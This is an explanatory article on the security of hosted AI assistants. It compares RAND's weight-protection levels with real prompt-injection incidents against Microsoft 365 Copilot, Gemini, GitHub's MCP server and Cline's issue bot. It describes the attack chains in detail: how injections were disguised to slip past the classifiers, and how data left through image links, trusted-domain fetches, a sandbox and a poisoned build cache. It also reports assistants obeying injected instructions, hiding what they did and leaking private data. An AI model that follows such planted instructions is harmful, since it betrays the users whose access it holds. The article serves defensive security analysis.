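# Security risks of hosted AI models and the limits of controlling weight access

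## How a hosted model is built and what weight control protects

A hosted AI model runs on servers that its users do not control. They reach it over a network, through an app such as ChatGPT or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The core of the model is its weights, the numbers set during training, which can take up terabytes of storage. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own or rented hardware and alter it, for instance by training away its refusals. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, making the model open-weight, while others keep them secret. Weight control means limiting who can copy, read or change the weights.

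Besides the model's weights, a hosted system contains login systems, databases, connected tools, software libraries, logs, and often servers that belong to other companies. System-level security means the measures that protect all of these. An attacker who wants a company's email has little use for the weights, so a provider may guard them very well and still leak its customers' data. Which protection matters at each point depends on where the data goes, and following one request is enough to show this.

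### One request from start to finish

Suppose an employee asks the assistant in her email program to find what the supplier wrote about the March delivery and draft a reply. Microsoft 365 Copilot is one such assistant, and Microsoft documents the main steps of its design.

A user's prompt starts in an app on her laptop. Anyone who controls the laptop, the app or a browser extension with wide permissions can read or change the prompt before it is sent. The app encrypts the request and sends it to a gateway, the server that checks who has signed in and rejects traffic that exceeds the provider's limits. Someone watching the network between the app and the gateway can see the size and timing of the packets but not the words. The gateway normally decrypts the request to pass it on, so staff with access to that machine, or an intruder who takes it over, can read or alter the request.

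Next, a coordinating program that Microsoft calls the orchestrator receives the request, coordinates safety checks and logs the exchange for later audits. It also searches the employee's emails, chats and files for material relevant to the question, a step Microsoft calls grounding. The search runs under her own permissions, so Copilot cannot fetch a document that she could not open herself. But this rule does not limit who can write the text that Copilot retrieves. The supplier wrote the emails that the search returns, colleagues can edit the shared files, and any stranger who knows her address can send her an email.

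The orchestrator now joins the operator's standing instructions, the employee's request and the retrieved emails into the prompt, the single text that contains everything the model receives for one answer. The prompt goes to a model server, which holds the weights in the memory of specialised chips, and the model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Another company's model can answer a Copilot prompt. For example, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is a subprocessor for Microsoft, meaning a contractor that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. Whoever runs the model server can in principle read the prompt or swap the model without the employee noticing. Her emails do not enter the weights, though, because the weights stay the same from one request to the next and Microsoft does not use prompts or answers to train the underlying models.

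Many assistants can also act by writing tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format that the surrounding software carries out. A call might read a mailbox, query a calendar or run a program. The software holds the passwords and keys, makes the call and adds the result to the prompt so the model can continue. A model that can call tools in several steps to carry out a task is an agent. Each tool exposes the system to another group of people, because whoever operates the tool sees the call, and whoever can write into its results can add text to the model's prompt.

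Last, the app renders the answer. It turns plain text into formatting, links and pictures, and to show a picture it may have to fetch it from a web address that the model wrote. That request can carry data out of the system to an attacker, which makes rendering a possible exfiltration channel. The exchange also remains in the employee's chat history and in the logs. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, count insiders and operators who can open logs, prompts and data stores as a separate class of attacker. They also point out that each place data can leak from needs its own remedy. For example, stopping a model from memorising its training data does not prevent a search function from returning documents too freely.

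### Why a model confuses data with instructions

The prompt contains the employee's request and the supplier's emails as tokens in one sequence. Developers put markers between them and train models to give the operator's instructions priority. But the markers are tokens too, and how reliably the model follows them depends on its training. An instruction in an email can therefore change the answer. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the assistant, and indirect when the text arrives in an email, a web page or a file. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish it from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety rules. An injected instruction can be ordinary, such as a request to forward a message.

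In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so. This resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database never runs the input as a command. A language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. David C concludes that developers may never fully fix prompt injection and should work on making it rarer and less harmful.

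The harm depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. This problem is much older than language models. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* illustrates it with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the output file, and because the compiler had permission to write to it, it overwrote the records.

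Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own and the customer's, and could not specify which it was using for each file. Tymshare first patched the system to let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred a capability, a single reference that both names a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would then use a capability supplied by the customer to write its debugging output, and one of its own to write its statistics.

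The assistant in the email program is in the same position as the compiler. It uses the employee's access rights to read her mailbox, and perhaps to send from it, but it also takes in text from people who don't have those rights. Suppose a stranger's email gets the assistant to look up a password and send it out. The request runs under the employee's account and touches only what she is allowed to see, so it passes the permission checks, and the rule that keeps users out of their colleagues' files doesn't prevent it.

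The assistant is harder to repair than the compiler for two reasons. Only a customer could misuse Hardy's compiler, but an attacker can email an injection to the assistant without having an account. The compiler also wrote its statistics and debugging output for separate purposes known in advance, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each, whereas a model's tool calls all come from the same stream of text. For this reason, David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that an injection can do whatever an attacker with direct access to the tools could do.

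### What an attacker can take

The path of the request passes several things worth stealing or misusing:

- The weights, on the model servers and wherever the developer trains, tests or stores the model. The developer cannot call back a stolen copy, and the thief can run it with no one monitoring its use.
- Algorithmic know-how, meaning the techniques by which a developer builds and runs its models. It exists in code and documents and in the heads of staff.
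- Users' data: prompts and answers, the emails and files that retrieval adds to them, and the copies in histories and logs.
- Credentials, such as passwords, API keys and the session tokens that keep a user signed in. A stolen key often works outside the assistant too.
- The power to act. An attacker who can trigger tool calls can send mail, change files or run code under someone else's name, sometimes without reading anything.
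- Access to the model's capabilities. A person who gets into an account for a restricted model can use what the model can do, within the limits of that account, without ever holding its weights.

The emails, many of the credentials and much of the authority to act belong to customers, who can lose them even when the developer's weights and know-how are safe.

### RAND's security levels for weights

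The best-known framework for weight control comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND. It examines what it would take to protect the weights of the most advanced models from attackers of different strengths. The report focuses on weights rather than other assets because they are the product of nearly everything that makes a model expensive to develop. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while the report estimates that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets, because several terabytes of data have to be moved over a network or on a device, whereas an engineer can memorise a model's architecture.

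The study draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Some are ordinary security failures, such as outdated software or guessed passwords. Others involve espionage or force, including bribery, planted job candidates, signals that leak from hardware, and military takeover. Five are specific to AI, including prompts that cause the system to run code and attempts to reconstruct or imitate a model from its answers. The experts rated how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker. In their ratings, eight vectors are realistic only for the two strongest classes, which are essentially states.

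Five security levels (SL1 to SL5) correspond to five classes of attacker, which the study defines by staff, time and money. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel about know-how, reuses these classes. The levels are cumulative, and the last column lists only some of what each one adds.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Attacker's resources for one operation | Examples of added measures |
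|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access control, basic encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Storage of weights on servers only, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
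| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Confidential computing, in the SL4 row, means running the model inside protected hardware that shields the data from other software on the same machine. The experts strongly agreed that it was promising, but it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

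Most of the advice is about reducing the number of copies of the weights, the number of people with access to them and the number of ways to read them. Nevo and colleagues want developers to gather all copies onto a few monitored systems and to let staff work with the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy. They ask for several independent layers of defence, so that if one fails, another still protects the weights. They also want developers to defend against every attack vector, because an attacker needs only one weak point, such as a forgotten copy on a badly protected server. In a newsletter on the study, RAND listed steps that laboratories could take immediately: cut the number of people with access to weights, set up insider-threat programmes, and bring in outside teams to attack the system as a real adversary would.

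The experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. On SL4 and SL5, opinions ranged from believing that SL3 measures are enough against any attacker to believing that no system can seriously hinder a top state operation. The study judged that SL5 was not achievable in 2024.

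### The extension to know-how

Controlling access to a model's weights does not protect the developer's knowledge of how the model was made, which a rival could use to build another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same method to this knowledge, which they call algorithmic insights and define as the novel techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months.

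They list 44 vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new, and most of those involve people or physical spaces: former employees, elicitation in conversation, surveillance from outside and inside the building, and someone looking over a researcher's shoulder. An idea that fits into a few sentences can leak by any of these routes, but a weight file could not. The main remedy is compartmentalisation, which gives each person only the know-how their work requires. At the highest levels the restrictions are severe and include limits on travel and possibly living quarters on site.

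A thief can use stolen weights as soon as they are loaded. A stolen insight, such as a training method, is worth little to someone without chips, data and engineers, but a thief who has all three can use it for every later model. A developer may therefore reasonably protect weights and insights to different degrees. The study also treats hosted assistants as a danger to the developer. An internal coding assistant that can search the whole codebase may show one team's secrets to another, and the fourth insight level rules out AI code assistants that do not run locally.

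### What the frameworks cover

Nevo and colleagues cover only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. They acknowledge that a model's integrity and availability matter, as does misuse through legitimate APIs, but leave these to others. They also exclude prompt injection unless it leads to code execution. The sequel covers the confidentiality of know-how. So neither framework is designed to protect a customer's emails, the authority an assistant gets from its user, or access to a model through an account.

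The boundary is less sharp in practice because many of the measures are ordinary good security. SL1 already includes multifactor login, regular software updates and the narrowest permissions that a job allows. SL3 adds an inventory of the software in use and monitoring for malicious queries. A provider that does all this will also close some routes to customers' data, and the monitoring might catch a crude prompt injection in an email. But restricting access to the weights does not stop a hostile email from making an assistant search its own user's mailbox, because that attack uses only permissions the customer granted.

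RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 facilities that would protect the data in users' requests as well as weights and algorithms, using strict partitions and one-way data links. The design relies on proven technologies, so developers could start building now, which revises RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was out of reach. The facilities would have limited connectivity and fixed software, so they would suit an office assistant that needs a live mailbox and the open web poorly. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

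An incident at a hosted system therefore raises four questions. Did the victim lose weights, know-how, data, credentials, control over actions, or control over who may use the model? How did the attacker get in, and at which step of the request's path? Did the attacker obtain the weights, and did the attack require them? The two answers can differ, because some attackers prepare an attack on an open-weight model and then try it on a closed one. Which measure would have stopped the attack? It would have to be a control on the route the attacker took, and a provider can reach a high security level without having a control there.

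## Microsoft 365 Copilot: emails and links that made it leak data

Researchers have repeatedly made Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant from the example above, leak data and have published how they did it. Their main disclosures are EchoLeak (June 2025), SearchLeak (June 2026) and ReLeak (December 2026). In each case, the attacker had to get instructions into Copilot's prompt without having an account at the victim's company, and then get the data out even though Copilot shows its answers only to the signed-in user.

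### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, found the EchoLeak vulnerability in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that begins with one email from any outside address. The victim only has to ask Copilot an ordinary work question that leads it to retrieve the email. She doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, so researchers call this a zero-click attack.

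Aim Labs had to get Copilot to retrieve the email. Search systems of this kind often turn each passage of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and fetch the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the question. A short email on one subject would match few questions, so Aim Labs wrote a long one for the system to split into chunks. Each chunk had a heading on a common office topic, such as onboarding or leave, with the same instructions underneath.

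Aim Labs had also considered changing random characters in the text to scatter the copies more widely. In a trial with an OpenAI embedding model, such changes could make a passage less similar to its original than a phrase about greeting cards is to one about the philosophy of science. Aim Labs could not tune the changes for Copilot because it did not know which embedding model Copilot used, but the headings turned out to be enough.

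Next, the email had to get past a classifier that Microsoft runs to catch injections before they reach the model. Microsoft calls these cross-prompt injection attacks, or XPIA. Aim Labs addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned Copilot or AI, and the classifier let the email through. A message that asks an employee to gather project documents looks like normal office mail. Ravia adds that developers need good examples of real injections to train such classifiers, and that these are scarce.

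Once the email was in the prompt, its instructions directed Copilot to pick out the most sensitive information in the model's context. This could come from the earlier conversation, the documents Copilot had fetched for the user's question, or the names of the user and her organisation. Copilot can fetch from the user's mailbox, her OneDrive files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats, so a question about a planned acquisition could bring confidential papers into the same context as the attacker's email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University, that the email could coerce Copilot into accessing internal files. Ravia's account supports a slightly narrower claim, that the user's own activity brings the files into the context and the email makes the model leak them. In both accounts, Copilot uses the employee's access on the attacker's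 behalf, as the compiler did in Hardy's story.

Copilot could not send email on its own, so Aim Labs used web addresses to get the data out of the company. A web address can include extra text, and a web server can log every address requested from it. If Copilot writes a link to the attacker's server with a secret at the end of the address, a user who clicks the link sends the secret to the attacker.

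Microsoft had anticipated this and removed outside links from Copilot's answers. But the answers use Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text, which lets a link's address appear either right beside the link text or further down the page, like a footnote. Microsoft's filter recognised only the first form.

A user has to click a link, but a browser fetches an image as soon as it displays the answer. Like links, Markdown images can be written in footnote form, which the filter also missed. The remaining obstacle was a rule in the browser.

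### Why the browser rule failed

A website can send the browser a Content Security Policy, which lists the domains from which a page may load material. Copilot's list for images had nearly thirty entries, most of them Microsoft's own, so the browser would block an image from the attacker's server.

The browser would, however, load images from Microsoft Teams, which had a preview service that accepted a web address as part of a request and fetched whatever was there. Aim Labs had Copilot write an image address that pointed to this service and contained the attacker's address, with the stolen data attached. The browser sent the request because Teams was on the list of allowed sites. A Teams server then contacted the attacker's server and delivered the data. A Content Security Policy applies only to requests from the browser, so it did not block the one from the Teams server.

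Security engineers call this server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a trusted server to make a request the outsider chose. The browser rule worked as designed, but by allowing images from Teams, it in effect let the browser contact any site that Teams would fetch.

The list also allowed every site under SharePoint's domain, where any customer, including an attacker, can create a site. Aim Labs tried this route first but found that the victim would have to accept an invitation to the site, which the Teams route did not require.

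Microsoft could fix such a vulnerability in several ways, each with a drawback. It could take a domain off the list, but then legitimate pictures from that domain would stop loading. It could stop the service from fetching arbitrary addresses, but link previews depend on such fetches, and engineers would have to find every service under every listed domain that does the same. Or it could prevent the model from putting private data into addresses, but that brings back the problem of controlling what the model writes.

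Microsoft started fixing the flaw in the spring and finished the fix on its servers in May 2025. On June 11 it published an advisory for the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to Reddy and Gujral, the patches reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. Microsoft also began to strip footnote-style links and embedded images from incoming outside content. The company found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer.

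### SearchLeak and other attacks that start with a link

Researchers at the security company Varonis found a different way to insert text into the prompt. It requires one click from the victim, but the link leads to a genuine Microsoft page.

Varonis's first attack of this type, Reprompt, targeted Copilot Personal, the consumer version. In Varonis's account, which the Cloud Security Alliance republished, clicking the link started a session in which the attacker's server supplied one command after another. The leak continued after the user closed the chat. The later commands were not in the link, so nobody could tell from it what the attacker was after. Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web.

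*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) shows that the same entry point worked in Copilot Enterprise Search, which companies use to search their own emails, meetings and files. A link to the search page can include a query in its web address. Copilot treated this query as a prompt and followed any instructions in it. An attacker could put instructions in a link and send it by email or chat. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot carried out the instructions under the victim's account. Phishing filters were unlikely to block the link because it pointed to a real Microsoft domain.

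This entry point also avoids some defences that might work against a hostile email. Reddy and Gujral suggest marking text from outside senders so that the model treats it as information rather than instructions. In SearchLeak, the attacker's text came in through the search box, which is meant for the user's own words, so there was no text from an outside sender to mark.

The attacker could also reach more data than in EchoLeak as Ravia describes it, because the instructions could tell Copilot what to search for. The attacker could reach any emails, calendar entries, SharePoint documents and OneDrive files that the victim could open. In Taler's demonstration, Copilot looked up an email and took only its title. Services often put one-time security codes in email titles, so a title alone may let the attacker into another account.

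Varonis again used an image to get the title out. Microsoft tried to prevent this by wrapping Copilot's answer in a code block, so that the browser would display any web-page code as plain text without running it. But Copilot shows its answers while it is still writing them, and the wrapping happened only once the answer was complete. The browser therefore ran the image code and requested the image before the safeguard took effect, a flaw programmers call a race condition.

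The browser's list of allowed domains included Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Users can search Bing with a picture by giving the picture's web address, and Bing's servers then fetch it. Varonis made such a request with an address on the attacker's server that contained the stolen title. Bing sent the title to that server when it tried to fetch the picture, much as Teams had done in EchoLeak.

Microsoft gave SearchLeak the number CVE-2026-42824 on June 4, 2026 and rated it critical. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports numerical scores below that level, 6.5 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* notes that Microsoft has fixed the flaw and that users did not need to do anything. Taler does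 not describe the repair, but recommends that developers clean the model's output when the browser displays it and treat any allowed domain that fetches user-supplied URLs as a possible route for leaking data.

Varonis found another attack chain, CoSnitch, in the consumer version of Copilot by asking the assistant about its own defences. Copilot's refusals included reasons, which the researchers used to plan their next questions. They eventually learned how to build a link that ran a prompt as soon as someone clicked it.

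TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes two things that made CoSnitch worse. If a user had connected Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar to Copilot, the attacker could get data from those as well. An attacker could also prepare a web page that planted instructions in Copilot's permanent memory when the user asked Copilot to summarise it. Those instructions would survive a password change and the re-enrolment of the user's devices, which are normal responses to a break-in. Varonis reported CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301, severity score 8.8) in December 2025, and Microsoft later patched it on its servers.

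### ReLeak

In September 2025 the network security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security, and the team behind EchoLeak became part of Cato AI Labs. The team's *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on December 3, presents three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the team used AI agents to generate malicious prompts and test them on Copilot.

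As in EchoLeak, the instructions arrived in an outside email, which Copilot retrieved while working on a normal request. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* that Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed one that the researchers presented as a business requirement. Microsoft's injection classifier did not stop any of the three attacks. Once it followed the instructions, Copilot could retrieve whatever the employee had permission to see, including emails, documents and financial information.

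What was new was the number of ways out:

| Way out | What contacted the attacker's server | Catalogue number | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in Copilot's answer | Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | November 15 |
| Link in a file that Copilot created | Microsoft's background services | CVE-2026-124132 | November 11 |
| Code that Copilot ran | The code sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | September 17 |

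The image attack was similar to SearchLeak. Copilot put confidential data into an image address, the browser loaded the image, and Bing passed the data to the attacker's server.

In the second attack, which did not need a browser, the researchers got Copilot to write a link containing confidential data into a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file. Copilot saved the file to OneDrive or SharePoint, where Microsoft's background services fetched the link while processing the file and so sent the data out. This could happen after the chat had ended, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. Neither a Content Security Policy nor a filter that cleans only the text of the answer can prevent such a leak, because the data is in the file.

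For the third attack, Cato's researchers used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python programs in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic, but the researchers found ways around the block. Their program sent the data to an outside server without going through a trusted service. A program can also send far more data than fits in a web address.

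Each of the three attacks worked on its own. An attacker could also have combined them, though Cato did not demonstrate all three together.

Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between July 29 and August 20, 2026. The patch dates imply that Microsoft closed the sandbox route within 50 days and needed at least 87 days for the image route. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft again made the fixes on its side and customers did not need to do anything. When Cato published, only the sandbox flaw had a full entry in the public catalogue. The other two entries were still empty, so outsiders could not use them to check what Microsoft had changed.

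Cato knows of no case in which an attacker stole a customer's data this way, but a victim would probably not notice. In EchoLeak, for example, the attacker's email included an instruction not to cite it as a source, and the employee would have seen at most a broken image. Microsoft is more likely to know, because its own servers made the requests to the attacker. If it kept records of those requests, it could search them for earlier cases. Its statement that EchoLeak affected no customers is therefore stronger evidence than an absence of complaints would be.

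### Has Microsoft made progress?

Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, and Ravia's report on EchoLeak ends by recommending Aim's own product, so Cato benefits from a harsh verdict. But the flaws are not in dispute, since Microsoft patched all of them.

The first part of the charge, that an outside email can still give Copilot instructions, is true. The attackers also used much the same trick both times. In 2025 they addressed their instructions to the human recipient, and in 2026 they invoked a business requirement. But if David C is right that developers may never fully fix prompt injection, one successful injection is weak evidence of the quality of Microsoft's work. The classifier does seem to stop crude attempts, and attackers have to disguise their instructions.

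Cato has a stronger case on the routes by which data leaves, which are a fairer test because ordinary engineering can close them. In 2025 Ravia published Copilot's full list of allowed image domains, which included Bing and Teams. After EchoLeak, Microsoft had good reason to check every service on that list for the same weakness. A year later Varonis got data out through Bing, and Cato did so again after Microsoft had patched the route Varonis used. Microsoft seems to have fixed particular routes as outsiders reported them, without fixing the general problem that trusted servers fetch any address they receive.

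Microsoft's layers of defense also have some value. EchoLeak and SearchLeak each needed several flaws at once, and Taler writes that SearchLeak would have failed without any one of its three. A defender can therefore stop such an attack by fixing any one flaw, and the attacker then has to find a complete new chain. Copilot has also gained functions, such as running code and creating files, and each adds new ways for data to leak. The number of discoveries also depends partly on how hard people look. Cato searched with AI agents, which can try many more prompts than a person can, so three new attacks do not prove that Copilot is less secure than it was in 2025.

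Infosecurity Magazine describes Microsoft's response to ReLeak as prompt. That seems right for the sandbox flaw, but less so for EchoLeak, which took about four months from report to fix, and Reprompt, which took about five. During that time, customers were exposed without knowing it.

Once a fix was ready, though, every customer had it, which is an advantage of hosted software. When companies install an assistant on their own machines, each has to apply the update, and some will do it late or never. But until a hosted assistant is fixed, its customers depend entirely on the provider. Ravia knew of no setting that would have let an administrator prevent EchoLeak.

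Customers can at least limit what an attack would reach by tightening the permissions that restrict Copilot's searches, which are often looser than the employer intends. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* names outdated sharing settings, public links and overly broad group permissions as common causes. Files exposed this way used to be hard to find, but an assistant can find them quickly for a curious colleague or an attacker who controls the prompt.

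Tidying up permissions therefore reduces the damage from an injection but doesn't make one less likely. Michael Bargury, technology chief of the AI security company Zenity, compares keeping sensitive data away from agents to a game of Whac-a-Mole and recommends that companies also monitor what their agents do. Microsoft's own controls have also failed at times. The company has acknowledged and fixed a flaw that let Copilot summarise emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite policies meant to protect them.

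### Other assistants, and the role of the weights

Other companies have had this problem too. OpenAI patched a leak from ChatGPT's code sandbox in February 2026, and xAI's assistant Grok had a chat-history leak in August. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already known from a dozen products. He calls the underlying condition a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

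Removing any one of these stops the theft. But an office assistant that cannot read private files is of little use, and one that ignores all outside mail could not answer the question about the supplier's delivery. That is why so many of the defences in these cases try to stop data from leaving. They do nothing against injections that aim at an action, such as deleting a file, because these can do harm without sending any data to the attacker. A later section covers designs that limit what untrusted text can make an agent do.

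None of these attacks required the model's weights. Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time of EchoLeak, but Aim Labs had no copy of GPT-4 and did not know which embedding model Copilot's search used. Varonis learned about Copilot's defences by chatting with it. A real attacker would have needed only the victim's email address or a way to send her a link, not access to her Copilot.

A copy of the model's weights might have helped an attacker a little. The attacker could have tested many wordings without Microsoft seeing the attempts, or used automated methods to search for text that the model reliably follows, though plain business English was enough. But anyone with a Copilot subscription can test wordings on the real system, including its classifier, link filter and sandbox, which are not in the weight file.

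The emails never enter the model's weights, so a thief with a complete copy of GPT-4 would still have had to attack Copilot to read them. The controls that could have stopped EchoLeak were the injection classifier, the filter for Markdown links and the restrictions on what Teams would fetch.

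## Assistants made to misuse their tools: Gemini's calendar and Cline's release process

Attackers used Copilot to read data and send it out. If an assistant can also create events, change code or install software, an attacker can use it to do those things.

### A calendar invitation that exposed private meetings

Gemini, Google's assistant, can read a user's Google Calendar and add events to it. In January 2026 researchers at the security company Miggo showed how an outsider could use these two abilities to learn about someone's private meetings.

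The attacker creates a calendar event, writes instructions into its description and invites the victim. The instructions have no effect until the victim asks Gemini a routine question, such as whether she is free on Saturday. To answer, Gemini loads the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of her events into its prompt, including the attacker's instructions. The instructions are to summarise all her meetings on a certain day, create a new event with the summary in its description, and then reply that the time is free. The victim sees only that reply, but under many companies' calendar settings the attacker can open the new event and read the summary.

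Each tool call looked legitimate on its own. Gemini has to read the calendar to answer questions about it, and adding events is one of its normal functions. Both calls ran under the victim's account, so they passed the permission checks. Together, they put details of private meetings into an event that an outsider could see.

Miggo also presented the steps as a chore that the user always did by hand, so they read like a request she might have typed herself. The separate language model that Google used to check for malicious prompts did not flag them. Dataconomy (2026) reports that Google had also added defences after the security company SafeBreach published research on calendar invitations in August 2025. In attacks from that year, an invitation could make Gemini leak emails or operate smart-home devices, according to Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack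 Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack*. Google has since mitigated the flaw Miggo found as well.

The summary never went to an outside web address, so the link filters and browser rules that Microsoft relied on would not have stopped it. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the security company Praetorian as saying that any field, log or file a model can write to may become an exfiltration channel.

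### A bug report that opened private code

GitHub is a website where programmers keep code in public or private repositories. Anyone can file a bug report, called an issue, on a public repository. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to tools, and GitHub's MCP server lets an agent read repositories and propose changes to them. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how an issue on a public repository could expose a user's private repositories through this server.

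In the demonstration, a user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues in his public repository. One issue contained a request for a section about the author, based on his other repositories. Claude read the private ones and created a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could see, which revealed the names of private projects, the user's salary and his plan to move to South America. Willison sees his "lethal trifecta" here too, but this time a single tool supplied the private data, the strangers' text and the way to publish.

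GitHub could not fix the problem by patching its server, because every function worked as intended. Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session. This would have stopped the leak by preventing the agent from copying text from a private repository into a public one, but it would also prevent legitimate work that needs two repositories at once.

### Cline's issue bot and the tampered release

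Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installs. In December 2025 its maintainers added an automated job in which Anthropic's Claude read, sorted and responded to each new GitHub issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue. The job pasted the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt, and Claude had permission to run shell commands.

In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) describes testing this on a copy of the repository. He wrote an issue title that looked partly like an error message and included an instruction for Claude to install a helper package before continuing. A package can contain a script that runs during installation, so Claude had no chance to inspect the code first. Claude installed the package in every attempt.

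The job had few permissions. It could read the code and write to issues, and the only secret it could directly access was a key for Anthropic's API. But jobs on a repository's main branch share a cache, which stores files so that later jobs don't have to download them again. An attacker could not overwrite files in the cache, but GitHub deletes the least recently used ones when the cache exceeds 10 GB, and since November 2025 it has done so immediately. An attacker could fill the cache with junk and then store malicious files under the names of the deleted ones. The job that built Cline's nightly release at about 2 a.m. UTC would then load these files, and it held the credentials for publishing Cline.

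The nightly credentials also worked for ordinary releases. A single issue could in principle lead to a malicious update for everyone who used Cline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | Cline's maintainers add the issue bot |
| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately; he gets no substantive reply to this or to three later messages |
| January 28 | An unknown account opens an issue with injected instructions in its title |
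| January 31 to February 3 | Nightly release jobs fail in a way that suggests a poisoned cache |
| February 9 | Khan publishes; Cline removes the bot within 30 minutes and starts replacing credentials |
| February 10 | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials |
| February 17 | Someone publishes a tampered version, 2.3.0, which stays up for about eight hours |

*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) is Cline's own account. While replacing its credentials, the company deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers download the command-line version of Cline, and left the exposed token active. A management page showed no active tokens, so staff believed they had finished, and on February 11 Cline told Khan that it had revoked everything. An intruder used the exposed token six days later.

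The tampered version differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline's code editor extensions, the subject of most of Khan's warnings, were not affected. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Build systems also download packages automatically, so this is not a count of people. Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared because, unlike earlier releases, it had not come from Cline's automated pipeline with a signed record of its origin.

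OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, rates the incident's severity as low, and Rizwan writes that OpenClaw poses no security risk. Likhith disagrees, since OpenClaw has wide access to a machine's files and command line and keeps running in the background. He also cites a critical flaw in older versions of OpenClaw, but the script fetched the latest version, so that flaw probably did not apply. The low rating seems fair for what the script did, but it is a poor measure of the intruder's access, because the same token would have let the intruder publish a program that stole passwords.

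### How firmly the release is traced to the injection

Rizwan presents the issue bot as the way the token leaked. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Michael Bargury, 2026) provides outside evidence for this. Bargury recovered the deleted issue of January 28 from a public archive of GitHub activity, and its title closely copied one of Khan's test injections. The issue predates Khan's article by 12 days, so the attacker probably got the idea from Khan's test repository, which was public at the time.

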